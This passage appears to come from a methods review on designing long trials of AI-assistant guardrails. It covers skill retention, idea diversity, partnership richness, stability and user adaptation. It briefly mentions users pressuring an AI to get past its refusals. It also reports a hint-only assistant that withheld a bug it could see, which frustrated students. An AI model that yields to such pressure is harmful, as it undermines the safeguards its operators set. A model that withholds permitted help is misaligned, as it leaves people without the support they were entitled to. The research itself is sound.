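The large gap in the first experiment is partly an artefact of how the researchers excluded participants. They removed anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could pass by copying from the AI. The rule therefore removed weak participants only from the control group. In the second experiment, the researchers used a pretest that everyone took without AI, and the gap fell from 17 percentage points to 6. A guardrail trial should never use performance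 with AI help to decide whom to include.

Skipping is a useful measure because it separates giving up from getting the answer wrong. But these participants, unlike an analyst with a client waiting, had little reason to persevere. Liu and colleagues also tested people immediately after removing the AI, so we can't tell whether the effect fades within hours or builds up over months.

Their results by type of use are consistent with the tutor trial. In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and 77% for the control group. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated. Bastani and colleagues assigned participants to get hints, which makes their trial better evidence for the effect of a hint-only rule. Fan's paper also distinguishes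 the help a system offers from the thinking a person does. A hint-only assistant doesn't guarantee effort, since people can follow hints mechanically.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* found the opposite effect on unaided work. Its 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay. Those allowed to use AI scored higher on a test taken without it, by 0.28 SD the same day and 0.21 SD a week later. They mostly asked it to explain concepts. The few who had it do the work for them submitted better essays at first, but lost that advantage in the essays they wrote alone a week later.

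These students knew that tests would follow and that their performance affected their pay, which probably explains some of the difference from the persistence experiments. The senior patent lawyers also had reasons to maintain their skills, and they too did better unaided after using AI. If researchers announce the unaided tests in a long trial, people with a generous assistant may work harder to keep their skills, and the trial will understate the harm that the assistant would do in ordinary use. Participants have to know that there will be tests, but the researchers can withhold the dates and topics.

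Restrictions also have drawbacks. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026) tried to measure them in a trial with 132 programming students. All four of their assistants used GPT-4o and withheld complete solutions. The assistants differed in whether they asked guiding questions or gave brief direct explanations, and in whether they had access to the problem and the student's code.

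Students gave the lowest ratings to the assistant that could see everything but only asked questions. They rated its help in completing the tasks 3.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.1 to 4.3 for the other assistants. They were probably frustrated that it could see the bug but wouldn't name it. In that group, 23% used another chatbot, compared with 9% to 15% in the other groups, and 48% could fully explain a bug afterwards, compared with 50% to 67%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

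Every arm had guardrails, so the trial doesn't show that guardrails in general do harm. The average score was 2.98 out of 3, so the trial can't show which assistant led to the best code. Eastwood and colleagues also excluded students who never used their assigned assistant. If an assistant's style put people off early, the most dissatisfied students would be missing from its ratings. The most useful lesson for a long trial is probably that students can react quite differently to two hint-only assistants, so researchers have to specify how an assistant gives hints as carefully as they specify when it withholds answers.

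Making users work harder doesn't always help. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students that compared types of AI feedback. The odds that students revised their work were about three times as high when the feedback told them what to do as when it only prompted them to reflect. Withholding direct guidance may fail because it asks novices to do something they don't yet know how to do.

### Whether everyone has the same ideas

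Scoring each report separately can miss changes that show up only when the reports are compared. If 50 analysts use the same model, each might write a better report than before while all 50 recommend the same strategy, leaving their firm with fewer ideas to choose from.

One way to measure the quality of joint work is to have judges rate it without knowing which condition it came from. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) did this in *When ChatGPT is gone*, an early study from the time of GPT-4. They randomly divided 61 students into two groups and gave them creative tasks on seven consecutive days, such as finding unusual uses for everyday objects. One group had ChatGPT from day 2 to day 6. The judges agreed closely in their ratings of the ideas, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of at least 0.90.

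To measure similarity, the researchers used a language model that turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For two lists *A* and *B*, the cosine similarity is

*A* · *B* / (‖*A*‖ × ‖*B*‖)

Cosine similarity compares two answers that have each been converted to a list of numbers. It multiplies the lists number by number, adds up the results, and divides by the product of the lists' magnitudes. The result is close to 1 for answers with similar meanings and near 0 for unrelated ones. Averaging it over all pairs of people in a group shows how alike the group's ideas are.

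The ChatGPT group produced better ideas while using the tool. Their advantage largely disappeared when they worked without it on days 7 and 30, although one of the paper's tables still shows small differences in their favour on two measures. Their ideas also stayed more alike than the other group's. The groups started at almost the same similarity (0.35 and 0.36), but on day 30 it was 0.39 for the former ChatGPT users and 0.33 for the others.

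This finding needs replication before anyone relies on it. A group of 31 people contains 465 pairs, but each person appears in 30 of them, so the pairs provide much less information than 465 separate observations would. A few people with similar habits can shift the average. In the gene-editing experiment, by contrast, undergraduates who used AI wrote essays that were no more alike than those of students who didn't. Both groups had to explain established facts, which may have left less room for variety.

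A guardrail trial can test whether leaving the first ideas to the person preserves variety between partnerships. All the partnerships have to answer the same question, because reports on the same market will resemble each other more than reports on different markets, whatever the regime. Variety within a single partnership counts instead as part of its richness.

### Which outcomes to combine

For a trial lasting months, the main outcome should be the blind-scored quality of the same required reports in both arms, including reports that people finished after a refusal. Researchers also need to measure the share of reports delivered on time, the hours people spent on them, and how similar the reports are within each arm. They need to test people unaided before assignment, at the end, and again a few weeks later, recording both the quality of the work and how often people give up. User ratings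 are worth collecting because they may help predict who will leave, but they can't replace any of these measures.

The outcomes may still conflict, and the right compromise depends on how much work people have to do without the assistant. Say the loose regime leads to scores of 70 with the assistant and 50 without it, while the strict regime leads to 68 and 58. If *p* is the share of work that people do unaided, the average quality of all their work is

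(1 − *p*) × assisted score + *p* × unaided score

This gives 70 − 20*p* for the loose regime and 68 − 10*p* for the strict one. The two are equal when *p* is 0.2, so the strict regime is better only if people do more than a fifth of their work alone. That share varies by job, and an employer may give unaided skill extra weight because people also need it to notice when the assistant is wrong.

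## How to measure richness and stability over months

Two analysts can get the same marks from blind graders even though they work with their AI assistants very differently. One argues with her assistant over every section and builds on their joint analyses from months ago. The other pastes a template into the chat each Monday and accepts the output. The first partnership is richer because its shared thinking is more varied, reciprocal and cumulative. To show this, researchers have to decide what to count in the logs and the finished reports.

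### From philosophy to four indicators

Philosophers have asked a related question about when an outside object becomes part of someone's thinking. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of whatever he needs to remember. To find a museum, Otto looks up the address in his notebook, while a woman called Inga recalls it. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that Otto therefore believed the museum was at that address even before he looked.

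"The Extended Mind" describes four features that make the case for counting Otto's notebook as part of his mind convincing. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get at its contents, and he automatically accepts what he reads. He also put the information there because he had consciously endorsed it, though the paper treats this last feature as debatable.

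Guardrails most directly affect ease of access. Clark and Chalmers allow for occasional disconnection, since Otto has to shower without his notebook, but concede that the notebook could not guide his actions if it were often unavailable when he needed it. By the same reasoning, Ruth's partnership could survive an occasional refusal but perhaps not regular refusals of her hardest questions. Past endorsement is uncertain in Karim's case because his assistant may save notes he has never read.

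Automatic acceptance is a poor standard for an AI assistant. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) points out that Otto doesn't check the facts in his notebook, but people should check what a language model tells them. Someone who uses a model well therefore fails the original test. *Revising Bloom's Taxonomy for Dual-Mode Cognition in Human-AI Systems* (Ayodele, Obayiuwana and colleagues, 2026) keeps a weaker version, in which people treat the AI's output as credible unless they have reason to override it. It also adds reciprocal adaptation, in which people change how they think to make use of the AI while their directions shape what it produces. Reciprocal adaptation is more useful for measuring richness, because an analyst who copies everything would pass the acceptance test.

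*Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems* (Heersmink, 2014) treats integration as a matter of degree along eight dimensions: information flow, reliability, durability, trust, how little attention the object takes to use, how easily the person can interpret it, how personalised it is, and how far using it transforms the person or the object. Information flow can be one-way, as from a road sign to a driver, or two-way. Heersmink places continuous reciprocal causation, in which the person and the object keep affecting each other, at the top of a related scale.

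A trial could score all eight dimensions, but the analyst with the Monday template might score high on trust, reliability and ease of use. Four narrower indicators focus on the shared thinking. They are adapted from the philosophers' ideas, and nobody has yet validated them as a set.

| Indicator | Idea behind it | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of tasks | Otto relies on his notebook in all sorts of situations | The effective number of task types |
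| Mutual revision | Information flows in both directions | How often each partner's contributions change the other's |
| Reuse of earlier shared work | The connection lasts, and the notebook holds what Otto endorsed before | The share of reports that develop something the pair made at least a month earlier |
| Initiative | Both parts of the system play an active role | Who starts each change of direction |

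A guardrail can shift some of these indicators by definition. A hint-only assistant writes no drafts to revise, and an assistant without memory can't bring up last month's work. Researchers should therefore count events that could happen with or without the guardrail. For example, they can count how often Ruth takes up, changes or rejects the assistant's contributions, including hints. They can also count an old analysis as reused whether the assistant remembers it or Ruth pastes it in.

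### Counting task types

A plain count of task types gives a task that someone brings every day the same weight as one they brought once. The effective number of types takes the shares into account:

effective number = exp(*H*), where *H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

Each *p* is the share of conversations about one type of task, and ln is the natural logarithm. *H* is the Shannon entropy, which is larger when conversations are spread more evenly over more types. If someone divides their conversations equally among five types, *H* is ln 5 and the effective number is 5.

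Suppose that in the first month, half of Ruth's conversations are about analysis, a quarter about drafting and a quarter about checking sources. Then

*H* = 0.5 × 0.693 + 2 × 0.25 × 1.386 = 1.04

and the effective number is exp(1.04) ≈ 2.8. By the sixth month, 90% of her conversations are about checking sources, with 5% for each of the others:

*H* = 0.9 × 0.105 + 2 × 0.05 × 2.996 = 0.39

The effective number has fallen to about 1.5, although a plain count would still find three types.

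The richness score depends on how much people use the assistant. Someone who has two conversations in a month can't score above 2, so a regime that discourages use will also seem to narrow the range of uses. Researchers can calculate everyone's score from the same number of randomly chosen conversations, perhaps 30 a month, and report total use separately.

The score also depends on how the researchers define the categories. If Ruth stopped bringing hard questions but still asked about analysis, drafting and sources equally often, her score would stay at 3. If the researchers had split each type into easy and hard questions, an even spread across the six categories would score 6 at first, and her score would drop to 3 once she stopped bringing the hard ones.

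### Revision, reuse and initiative

Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026), in *KOLAB*, offer a practical way to measure half of mutual revision. They recorded the screens of 50 professionals who worked with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, on problems from their own jobs in two sessions of about an hour each. Human annotators coded 692 responses to AI output. People adopted the output unchanged in 65.9% of cases, modified it in 19.1% and rejected it in 15.0%.

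Some of these responses happened outside the chat. For example, one architect rebuilt Claude's floor plan in design software, keeping the zoning but correcting the lobby. Conversation logs would not have shown this. Participants are unlikely to accept six months of screen recording, but researchers could compare what the assistant wrote with the finished report.

To measure mutual revision, researchers would also have to code what happens to the person's own contributions. When Karim shares a draft, they would record whether the assistant questions it and whether he changes it as a result. A cautious summary is the lower of the two revision rates. If Karim modifies 40% of the assistant's contributions but changes only 5% of his own passages in response to its comments, mutual revision is 5%. Raters should count only changes of substance, because people also rewrite drafts just to fix clumsy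 wording.

Having a model judge the partnership from the recordings may save money, but it can misjudge how satisfied people are. In Hayati and colleagues' tests, GPT-6's estimates of people's satisfaction with the collaboration correlated at only 0.38 with their actual ratings, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's at 0.08. The models tended to overrate the collaboration. If a long trial uses automatic coding, people should check a sample from each arm and from both early and late months.

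Measures of reuse should distinguish between developing earlier work and just retrieving it. Heersmink and Sutton make a similar distinction between most use of the Web and memory in a small group, whose members keep track of who knows what and coordinate what they know. Karim's assistant serves as storage if it fetches last quarter's table, but the pair's thinking becomes cumulative if they notice that the new figures contradict an assumption they made in March and revise that assumption. Raters could trace a few central claims in each report back through the logs, noting which ones came from earlier joint work and whether the pair changed them. Reuse will rise at first in every arm because a new partnership has nothing to reuse, so the fair comparison is between arms in the same month.

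To measure initiative, researchers can list the moments that changed the direction of the work, as Çögenli did for his two articles, and record who started each one. Hayati and colleagues' solo lead-in is easier to collect. It is the share of task time that passes before someone turns to the AI, so a person who first asks for help four minutes into a ten-minute task has a lead-in of 40%. People who reported a clearer plan before using the AI tended to have longer lead-ins (a correlation of 0.53).

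Initiative has no ideal value, because the person merely follows if the assistant starts everything, and the assistant contributes little thinking of its own if it starts nothing. Reporting the four indicators separately is therefore better than adding them into one richness score.

### What a quarter of a million conversations can show

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University examined who leads the work in a random sample of 249,834 conversations on the Claude.ai website between 25 April and 9 May 2026, whereas Hayati and colleagues studied 50 professionals. To protect privacy, Anthropic's software labelled and clustered the conversations, and the researchers saw only summaries.

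In 72% of conversations, the person led and the AI assisted. The AI worked alone or with minimal human input in 18.2%, and equal partnership and complete human control together made up less than 10%. The split depended heavily on the type of task. The AI worked largely by itself in 58.7% of conversations about creating slide decks but only 4.2% of those about troubleshooting consumer hardware.

A guardrail trial therefore has to compare initiative within each type of task. Suppose someone splits their conversations equally between slides and hardware, and behaves like the average user in each. The AI will work largely alone in about 31% of their conversations. If a new rule leads them to stop asking for slides, that figure falls to about 4%, even though they handle hardware problems exactly as before.

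Shao and colleagues also looked for friction, meaning anything that slowed a person's progress towards their goal, and found it in about half of the conversations. They asked whether the friction led to clarification and better work or only to delay. When people responded to friction by challenging the AI's reasoning, the outcome was productive in 81.5% of cases. The same distinction would be useful for refusals. A trial should also record when users pressure the AI to get past its refusals, as one group did.

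The study sampled conversations instead of following people, so it can't show whether any single partnership is rich. If four people each use an assistant for only one task, and the four tasks differ, their combined conversations have an effective number of 4, but each person's own number is 1. Because it didn't follow people, the study also can't measure reuse from one conversation to the next.

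The labels also need caution. The definition of equal partnership requires the person and the AI together to outperform either alone, which nobody can tell from a transcript. For each set of labels, the researchers coded ten conversations from a public collection and compared a model's labels with their own. The two agreed 56% of the time at first, so the researchers revised the model's instructions until its labels matched theirs on all ten. Even ten correct labels on new conversations would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 70%, and this match is weaker evidence because the instructions were revised using the same ten conversations. The broad finding that people usually lead may well hold despite labeling errors, but a trial looking for modest differences between arms would need to check the labels much more thoroughly.

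### Asking people whether it feels like teamwork

Questionnaires can measure how people experience a partnership, which logs don't record. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed two and tested them on 409 people in three studies. They distinguish integration within a single task from integration across repeated tasks. Someone who briefly consults a chatbot every day on many subjects has little integration within each task but a lot across tasks.

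The Perceived Cooperativity Scale concerns a single task. Its 14 statements cover, for example, whether the AI made its aims clear and responded to guidance. The Teaming Perception Scale is meant to measure the sense of being a team that builds up over time. It has nine statements, three each about the team, the partner's contribution and the person's own contribution. People rate each statement in both scales from 1 to 6.

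In the first study, 94 students played a cooperative card game with another person and with two AI systems. One system followed rules derived from human play. The other was trained by reinforcement learning, and its moves were harder to interpret.

| Average rating (1–6) | Human partner | Rule-based AI | AI trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
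| Sense of being a team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

Most of the ratings clearly distinguish good partners from bad ones. The students learned whether their partner was human before filling in the questionnaires, but this knowledge can't explain the large gap between the two AI systems.

Ratings of people's own contribution barely changed. Attig and colleagues suspect that people like to see themselves as cooperative, although the game also gave them little choice but to cooperate. The three statements about one's own contribution were only weakly consistent with each other, with an average reliability of 0.55, compared with 0.91 for the statements about the team. If a generous assistant gradually did more of Karim's thinking, he might keep rating his own contribution at 4.6.

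The cooperativity scale is the safer choice for a guardrail trial, in which people could complete it after each set report. But it correlated strongly with how competent people thought their partner was (0.74 on average), so a high score may mean little more than that people found the assistant competent. Neither scale measures whether the person and the AI changed each other's ideas. Attig and colleagues tested only short interactions, so nobody yet knows how the team scale performs in long partnerships, where it should be most informative.

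### Trend, variability and recovery

Stability is easier to define in numbers than richness if each week has a score, such as the mark for a short set task. Researchers can then measure the trend (the slope of a line through the scores), variability (how much the scores change from week to week) and recovery (how fully and quickly they return to their earlier level after an interruption).

Averages can hide differences in variability completely, as these two analysts' scores show.

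| | Scores in weeks 1–8 | Average | Trend per week | Week-to-week variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst | 70, 71, 70, 72, 71, 70, 71, 71 | 70.75 | +0.07 | 1.1 |
| Second analyst | 60, 82, 64, 80, 62, 79, 61, 78 | 70.75 | +0.57 | 18.1 |

The last column is the root mean square of successive differences. Researchers subtract each score from the next, square the differences, average the squares and take the square root. For the first analyst, the seven differences are 1, −1, 2, −1, −1, 1 and 0. Their squares add up to 9, and √(9/7) ≈ 1.1. For the second analyst, the squares add up to 2,290, and √(2,290/7) ≈ 18.1. Her scores swing so much that eight weeks of data are too few to show whether she has a real trend.

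The ordinary standard deviation would miss part of the difference because it ignores the order of the scores. If the second analyst had scored 60, 61, 62, 64, 78, 79, 80 and 82, her standard deviation would still be 9.8, but her week-to-week variability would be only 5.5. That pattern suggests a lasting improvement in the fifth week, whereas her original scores suggest that she can't rely on the partnership from week to week.

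Disagreement between judges also makes scores jump. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5, the differences between successive scores will have a standard deviation of √2 × 5 ≈ 7.1 even when the quality of the work never changes. Researchers who know the size of the error can correct for it by subtracting twice the error variance from the squared variability. The second analyst's corrected variability is √(327 − 50) ≈ 16.6.

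Researchers should calculate variability for each person before averaging across a trial arm. If one analyst's good weeks coincide with another's bad weeks, their average may look steady even though both vary. Low variability isn't always desirable, since someone who takes on harder kinds of work will probably have some bad weeks.

Researchers can observe how a partnership recovers only if something disrupts it. Instead of waiting for an outage, they can plan an interruption, such as one week in which the assistant has no access to earlier conversations. Participants would have to explain their projects again, which would show how much of the partnership's history they remember or have in their own files. The interruption could happen in week 14 for a randomly chosen half of the participants and in week 18 for the rest. Researchers could then use the second group's week 14 scores to estimate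 what the first group would have scored without the interruption.

A trial should report the initial drop, the time taken to recover and the total loss, because no single number describes recovery well. Suppose two analysts usually score 70. In the week of an interruption and the three weeks after it, one scores 58, 64, 68 and 70, and the other scores 66 every week. The first loses more at the start (12 points against 4) and more in total (20 against 16), but she is back to normal by the end, while the second is still 4 points below 70.

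The interruption has to affect both arms in the same way. A week without memory would change nothing for Ruth, whose assistant never had any, so her regime would seem very resilient. When the regimes differ in memory, a better test is to withdraw the whole assistant for a few days and follow the joint work after it returns. As with the unaided tests, participants should know that interruptions will come but not when, and none should fall just before an important deadline.

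### When the same rating changes its meaning

Ruth might rate her assistant's cooperation 4 out of 6 in both the first month and the sixth even though it has improved, because she has come to expect more. Researchers call such a change in the meaning of a person's ratings response shift. It can come from new standards, new priorities or a new idea of what cooperation is. Ruth's idea of cooperation might change, for instance, from doing what she asks to pointing out her mistakes.

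A simple model shows how this can mislead:

rating = starting point + weight × actual cooperation + random error

Suppose the starting point is 1.0, the weight is 0.8 and actual cooperation is 4.0 in the first month. Leaving out the error, the rating is 1.0 + 0.8 × 4.0 = 4.2. By the sixth month, cooperation has risen to 4.5, but higher expectations have lowered the starting point to 0.4. The rating falls to 0.4 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 4.0 even though cooperation improved.

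Researchers can test whether a scale measures the same thing each month, a property called measurement invariance. They fit a model that relates each statement on the questionnaire to cooperation through a weight and a starting point, then check whether these values stay the same from month to month. If the weights change, the statements no longer relate to cooperation in the same way. If only the starting points change, it is unsafe to compare average ratings between months. When only a few statements cause the problem, researchers can often let the values for those statements vary and base the comparison on the rest.

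But the test can't detect a shift that affects every statement equally, because that looks just like a real change in cooperation. One remedy is to have participants also rate the same few recorded conversations with an assistant in the first month and again in the sixth. The recordings haven't changed, so if Ruth rates them half a point lower in the sixth month, her standards have probably risen.

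A control arm removes any shift that both arms share, but different guardrails may produce different shifts. Under a strict regime, Ruth may come to expect little and be pleased by a good hint, while Karim, under a looser one, may come to take whole drafts for granted. Researchers therefore have to test equivalence between arms as well as between months. Attig and colleagues' data give some reason for concern. A model that assumes all the statements in their cooperativity scale measure one thing fitted acceptably for three versions of a fact-checking chatbot but poorly for a fourth, which offered sources unprompted. All four versions ran on the same underlying AI model, as the assistants in a guardrail trial should.

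### Telling a rich partnership from dependence

Someone who uses an assistant for everything, constantly returns to their shared notes and never has a bad week would score well on most of these measures. Critics could reasonably call this dependence. The objection is harder to dismiss because Clark and Chalmers, whose philosophy underlies the indicators, expect people to perform worse when they lose an external resource that is part of their thinking, just as they would if they lost part of the brain. On this view, a drop in performance is a sign of close integration, and Otto, who relies on a notebook because of his memory loss, has no reason to practise without it.

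Comparing people's unaided scores before and after months of partnership is a more useful way to tell whether they have become less able than measuring the drop when they lose the assistant, which can't settle the question by itself. Suppose two analysts both scored 55 unaided at the start, and both score 72 with the assistant after six months. Without it, one now scores 60 and the other 48. Both do worse without the assistant, but only the second has become less able than she was. Their richness and stability scores could be identical, so only the unaided tests would distinguish them.

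Ayodele and colleagues use a similar standard in education. They accept that students may work with AI before they can work alone, provided the students can eventually work without it when they need to. Otherwise the students have acquired "fluent incompetence", meaning they produce polished work they could not have done or judged themselves.

An unaided score can also fall for reasons unrelated to dependence. Margondai and colleagues discuss a study in which experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before AI assistance became routine, and in 22.4% afterwards. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the study covered only nineteen doctors, so the drop may not reflect lost skill. Margondai and colleagues contrast this study with a review of 57 studies, which found that older adults who used more technology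 had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. That review covered technology in general rather than generative AI, so it also leaves open whether using AI erodes skill.

In a trial, the unaided tests should be equally difficult at the start and the end, and the fairest evidence is the difference between the arms in how much their scores changed. If every group used AI, the researchers could find that Karim's regime preserved less skill than Ruth's, but not whether either of them would have done better without it.

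People can also lose the habit of starting work on their own. An analyst might still write a good report alone when a test requires it, yet never begin one without opening the assistant. Solo lead-in can reveal this in ordinary work. If it falls from 40% to 5% over six months while her unaided scores hold steady, she has kept the ability but rarely uses it. Her employer could not learn from a six-month trial whether the ability would last another year with so little use.

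## Separating the effect of guardrails from users' own adaptation

Suppose Ruth's firm gives her Karim's generous assistant at the start of month seven. If her reports are as good as his within a week, the strict rules held her back only while they applied. If a gap remains, six months under those rules have changed how she works. Random assignment lets researchers conclude that the regimes caused the gap in month six, but it doesn't show how much of the gap is an immediate effect of the current rules and how much comes from repeated exposure to them. Wang and Baiocchi distinguish these two parts.

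An employer choosing rules for new staff needs to know only their total effect. But if the employer might lift the rules for people who have worked under them for six months, it also needs to separate the rules' current effect from the effect of users' adaptation, because lifting the rules removes only the current effect right away.

### What changes in the user

Online companies met this problem long before chatbots, because people react differently to a new button on the day it appears than they do a month later. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on msn.com in which Microsoft replaced a button for its email website with one for its Mail app. Clicks rose by 28%, but the gap between the two versions shrank quickly from day to day. Sadeghi and colleagues believe that people kept clicking because they expected the email website. Microsoft stopped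 the experiment early to avoid annoying them. A guardrail trial that counted messages could be misleading in the same way, since Ruth may send more messages in her first month only because she is rephrasing requests that the assistant refused.

Over months, people can change in at least five ways, and only some of the changes would outlast the rules.

| Change | Example under Ruth's strict regime | If the firm lifted the rules |
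|---|---|---|
| Novelty | She tries the assistant on everything because it is new | The appeal may briefly return |
| Habituation | Refusals annoy her less by week 10, much as friendliness lost its appeal in the steering trial | She has no more refusals to get used to |
| Skill | She learns to build a conclusion from hints | She keeps most of the skill for a while |
| Habit | She works alone for an hour before opening the assistant | The habit may last until something disrupts it |
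| Choice of tasks | She keeps her hardest problems to herself | She has to try one again to discover that the assistant now helps |

User adaptation is lasting change in how a person uses an assistant, caused by experience with it. It includes changes in skill, habit and choice of tasks, the last of which is easy to overlook. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the share of Anthropic employees' interactive AI sessions spent on setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. If the average session had become more or less successful over those months, the new mix of work could have been the reason. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning the tasks themselves.

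Following the same people over time doesn't isolate adaptation either. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that individual employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Their comparison removes stable differences between employees, but a person who adopts a better tool may produce more without learning anything.

Asking people how they have changed is not enough either. Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September. HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες* reports that people who said they had lost a skill did not rate their capabilities lower than others. The researchers suspect that many people now count what they can do with AI as part of their own ability. If so, people could lose unaided skill without rating themselves any lower. This problem would add to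 the response shift that affects any repeated questionnaire.

*Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (News, 2026) reports that the average capability rating in that survey fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5 over the six months. Anthropic found no evidence that changes in Claude use explained the fall. The survey had no comparison group of people who don't use AI, so the cause could be the season, the job market or the AI.

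### How much people adapt

If people barely change how they use an assistant, most of the gap in month six comes from the current rules, and a shorter trial might be enough. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) present the best evidence for this view in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*. They studied 11,905 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. They counted anyone who had not used it in the previous three months as a new user. They divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last.

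Individual users changed little. Their messages became 6–10% more complex, judged by sentence length, and they completed 0–2% more tasks. The user population as a whole changed about three times as much over the same period, and the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes in individuals. Future heavy users already behaved differently in their early conversations. The population changed mainly because people who joined later had different habits.

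Some of this stability may come from the measures. A model labelled whether each task was complete, and when two people labelled a sample, they agreed on only 62% of it. Hicke and Tomlinson found that "incomplete" often meant the user had no concrete task, as when someone only typed "Hi". They also acknowledge that averages can hide people who change in opposite directions. If half of Karim's colleagues delegate more over time and half delegate less, the average can stay the same even though everyone has adapted.

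In another study of conversation logs, most of the adaptation happened at the very beginning. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed about 140,000 conversations by 7,955 users of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, and separated what people asked for from how they phrased it. Users kept making new kinds of request at a steady rate, roughly two for every three conversations, but their phrasing settled within three to five conversations. After that, the average user relied on two to four ways of asking. Different users settled on different phrasings, so they were not all learning the same best method.

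People who wrote "please" in any of their first five conversations used it in 29% of their later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Early use may create a habit, or these people may just have been polite from the start. Zhu and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations with a statistical model that gives each user a personal baseline. But whether someone said "please" early on is a fixed fact about that person, so the model can't fully separate the effect of early use from their general politeness, and the researchers make no causal claim.

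The two studies conflict less than they seem to. For someone active on 40 days, Hicke and Tomlinson's first quarter covers the first ten active days. If habits form within five conversations, they have usually formed before that quarter ends, so the first and last quarters will look alike. This can't be the whole explanation, because people active for only four to ten days also changed little, and their first quarter was one to three days. But even one day can contain several conversations, so comparing quarters is poorly suited to detecting very early learning.

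Neither study shows how people adapt to a rule imposed on them. The Copilot users could carry on as they liked, but Ruth has a reason to change whenever the assistant declines a request. Zhu and colleagues found a hint that habits can loosen when 246 users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The users' phrasing differed from their recent phrasing about as much as a beginner's varies. But they chose to try a new model, so they may have been inclined to experiment. If habits also loosen after a new rule, people's behavior in the first weeks will be a poor guide to their behavior in later months.

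A guardrail trial should therefore treat the first five conversations as a separate stage, because if a guardrail regime shapes users' habits at all, it probably starts there. If only one arm receives a half-hour tutorial, researchers could later attribute any effect it has to the guardrails.

### Experience or survivorship

Anthropic's own figures seem to support learning as the explanation. Its Economic Index report *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else, using a million conversations from Claude.ai and Anthropic's developer API during one week in February 2026. The long-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as assessed by Claude. The difference was about 3 points within the same narrow type of task, and 4 points after also adjusting for model, country and purpose.

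Survivorship could produce such a gap without anyone improving. Suppose 1,000 people sign up. Half of them succeed in 80% of their conversations and half in 60%, and neither half ever gets better. The average newcomer succeeds 70% of the time. Now suppose that 75% of the successful half but only 25% of the other half are still using the assistant six months later. The remaining 375 and 125 people have an average success rate of

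(375 × 80% + 125 × 60%) / 500 = 75%

Long-standing users are 5 points ahead even though nobody has learned anything. Adjusting for the task doesn't remove this gap if the people who left were less successful at the same tasks. Anthropic acknowledges both survivorship and the possibility that early adopters are more technical, and says its controls rule out only simple versions of this explanation.

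Survivorship would reconcile Anthropic's result with that of Hicke and Tomlinson, who found that heavy users were different from the start. It seems likely to explain much of the gap, but the evidence doesn't prove it. The studies cover different products almost two years apart, and Claude users may have had more to learn in 2026 than Copilot users had in 2024. A fairer test would take everyone who signed up in one month, including those who later left, and compare the early conversations of people who stayed with their own later ones.

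Comparing people by when they started can mislead in the same way. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed more than 10,000 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Those who started in the AI era submitted only one attempt at a problem more often than those who started well before it. Something other than AI may have changed between these generations of programmers, because an intermediate group, who started before either of the AI releases the study considers, behaved almost identically to the AI-era group at the same stage of their careers (a difference of 0.0002 in the share of single attempts).

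### Switching regimes within one person

A two-period crossover trial avoids comparing different people by giving each person both regimes. Half the participants, chosen at random, work under the loose regime for three months and then the strict one, while the other half start with the strict one. Each person is compared with themselves, so stable differences in skill cancel out, and the trial often needs far fewer people.

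The design fails if three months under one regime still affect people under the next. This is carryover, and with user adaptation we should expect it. Let *T* be the true advantage of the loose regime while it applies, *s* the average score under the strict regime in the first period, and *p* any change that affects everyone in the second period, such as harder tasks. *C*ₗ and *C*ₛ are the carryover from the loose and the strict regime. The average scores are then

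| Order | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Loose, then strict | *s* + *T* | *s* + *p* + *C*ₗ |
| Strict, then loose | *s* | *s* + *p* + *T* + *C*ₛ |

Within each row, researchers subtract the score under the strict regime from the score under the loose one. This gives *T* − *p* − *C*ₗ for people who started with the loose regime and *T* + *p* + *C*ₛ for people who started with the strict one. The average of the two is

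estimate = *T* − (*C*ₗ − *C*ₛ) / 2

The change between periods has cancelled out, but half the difference in carryover remains in the estimate. Suppose the loose regime improves reports by 0.30 SD while it applies, and the strict regime has no carryover. People who move from the loose regime to the strict one keep using the assistant's old drafts as templates, which raises their later scores by 0.20 SD. The estimate is then 0.30 − 0.20/2 = 0.20 SD, a third too small. If the loose regime left people out of practice and lowered their later scores by 0.20 SD, the estimate would be 0.40 SD.

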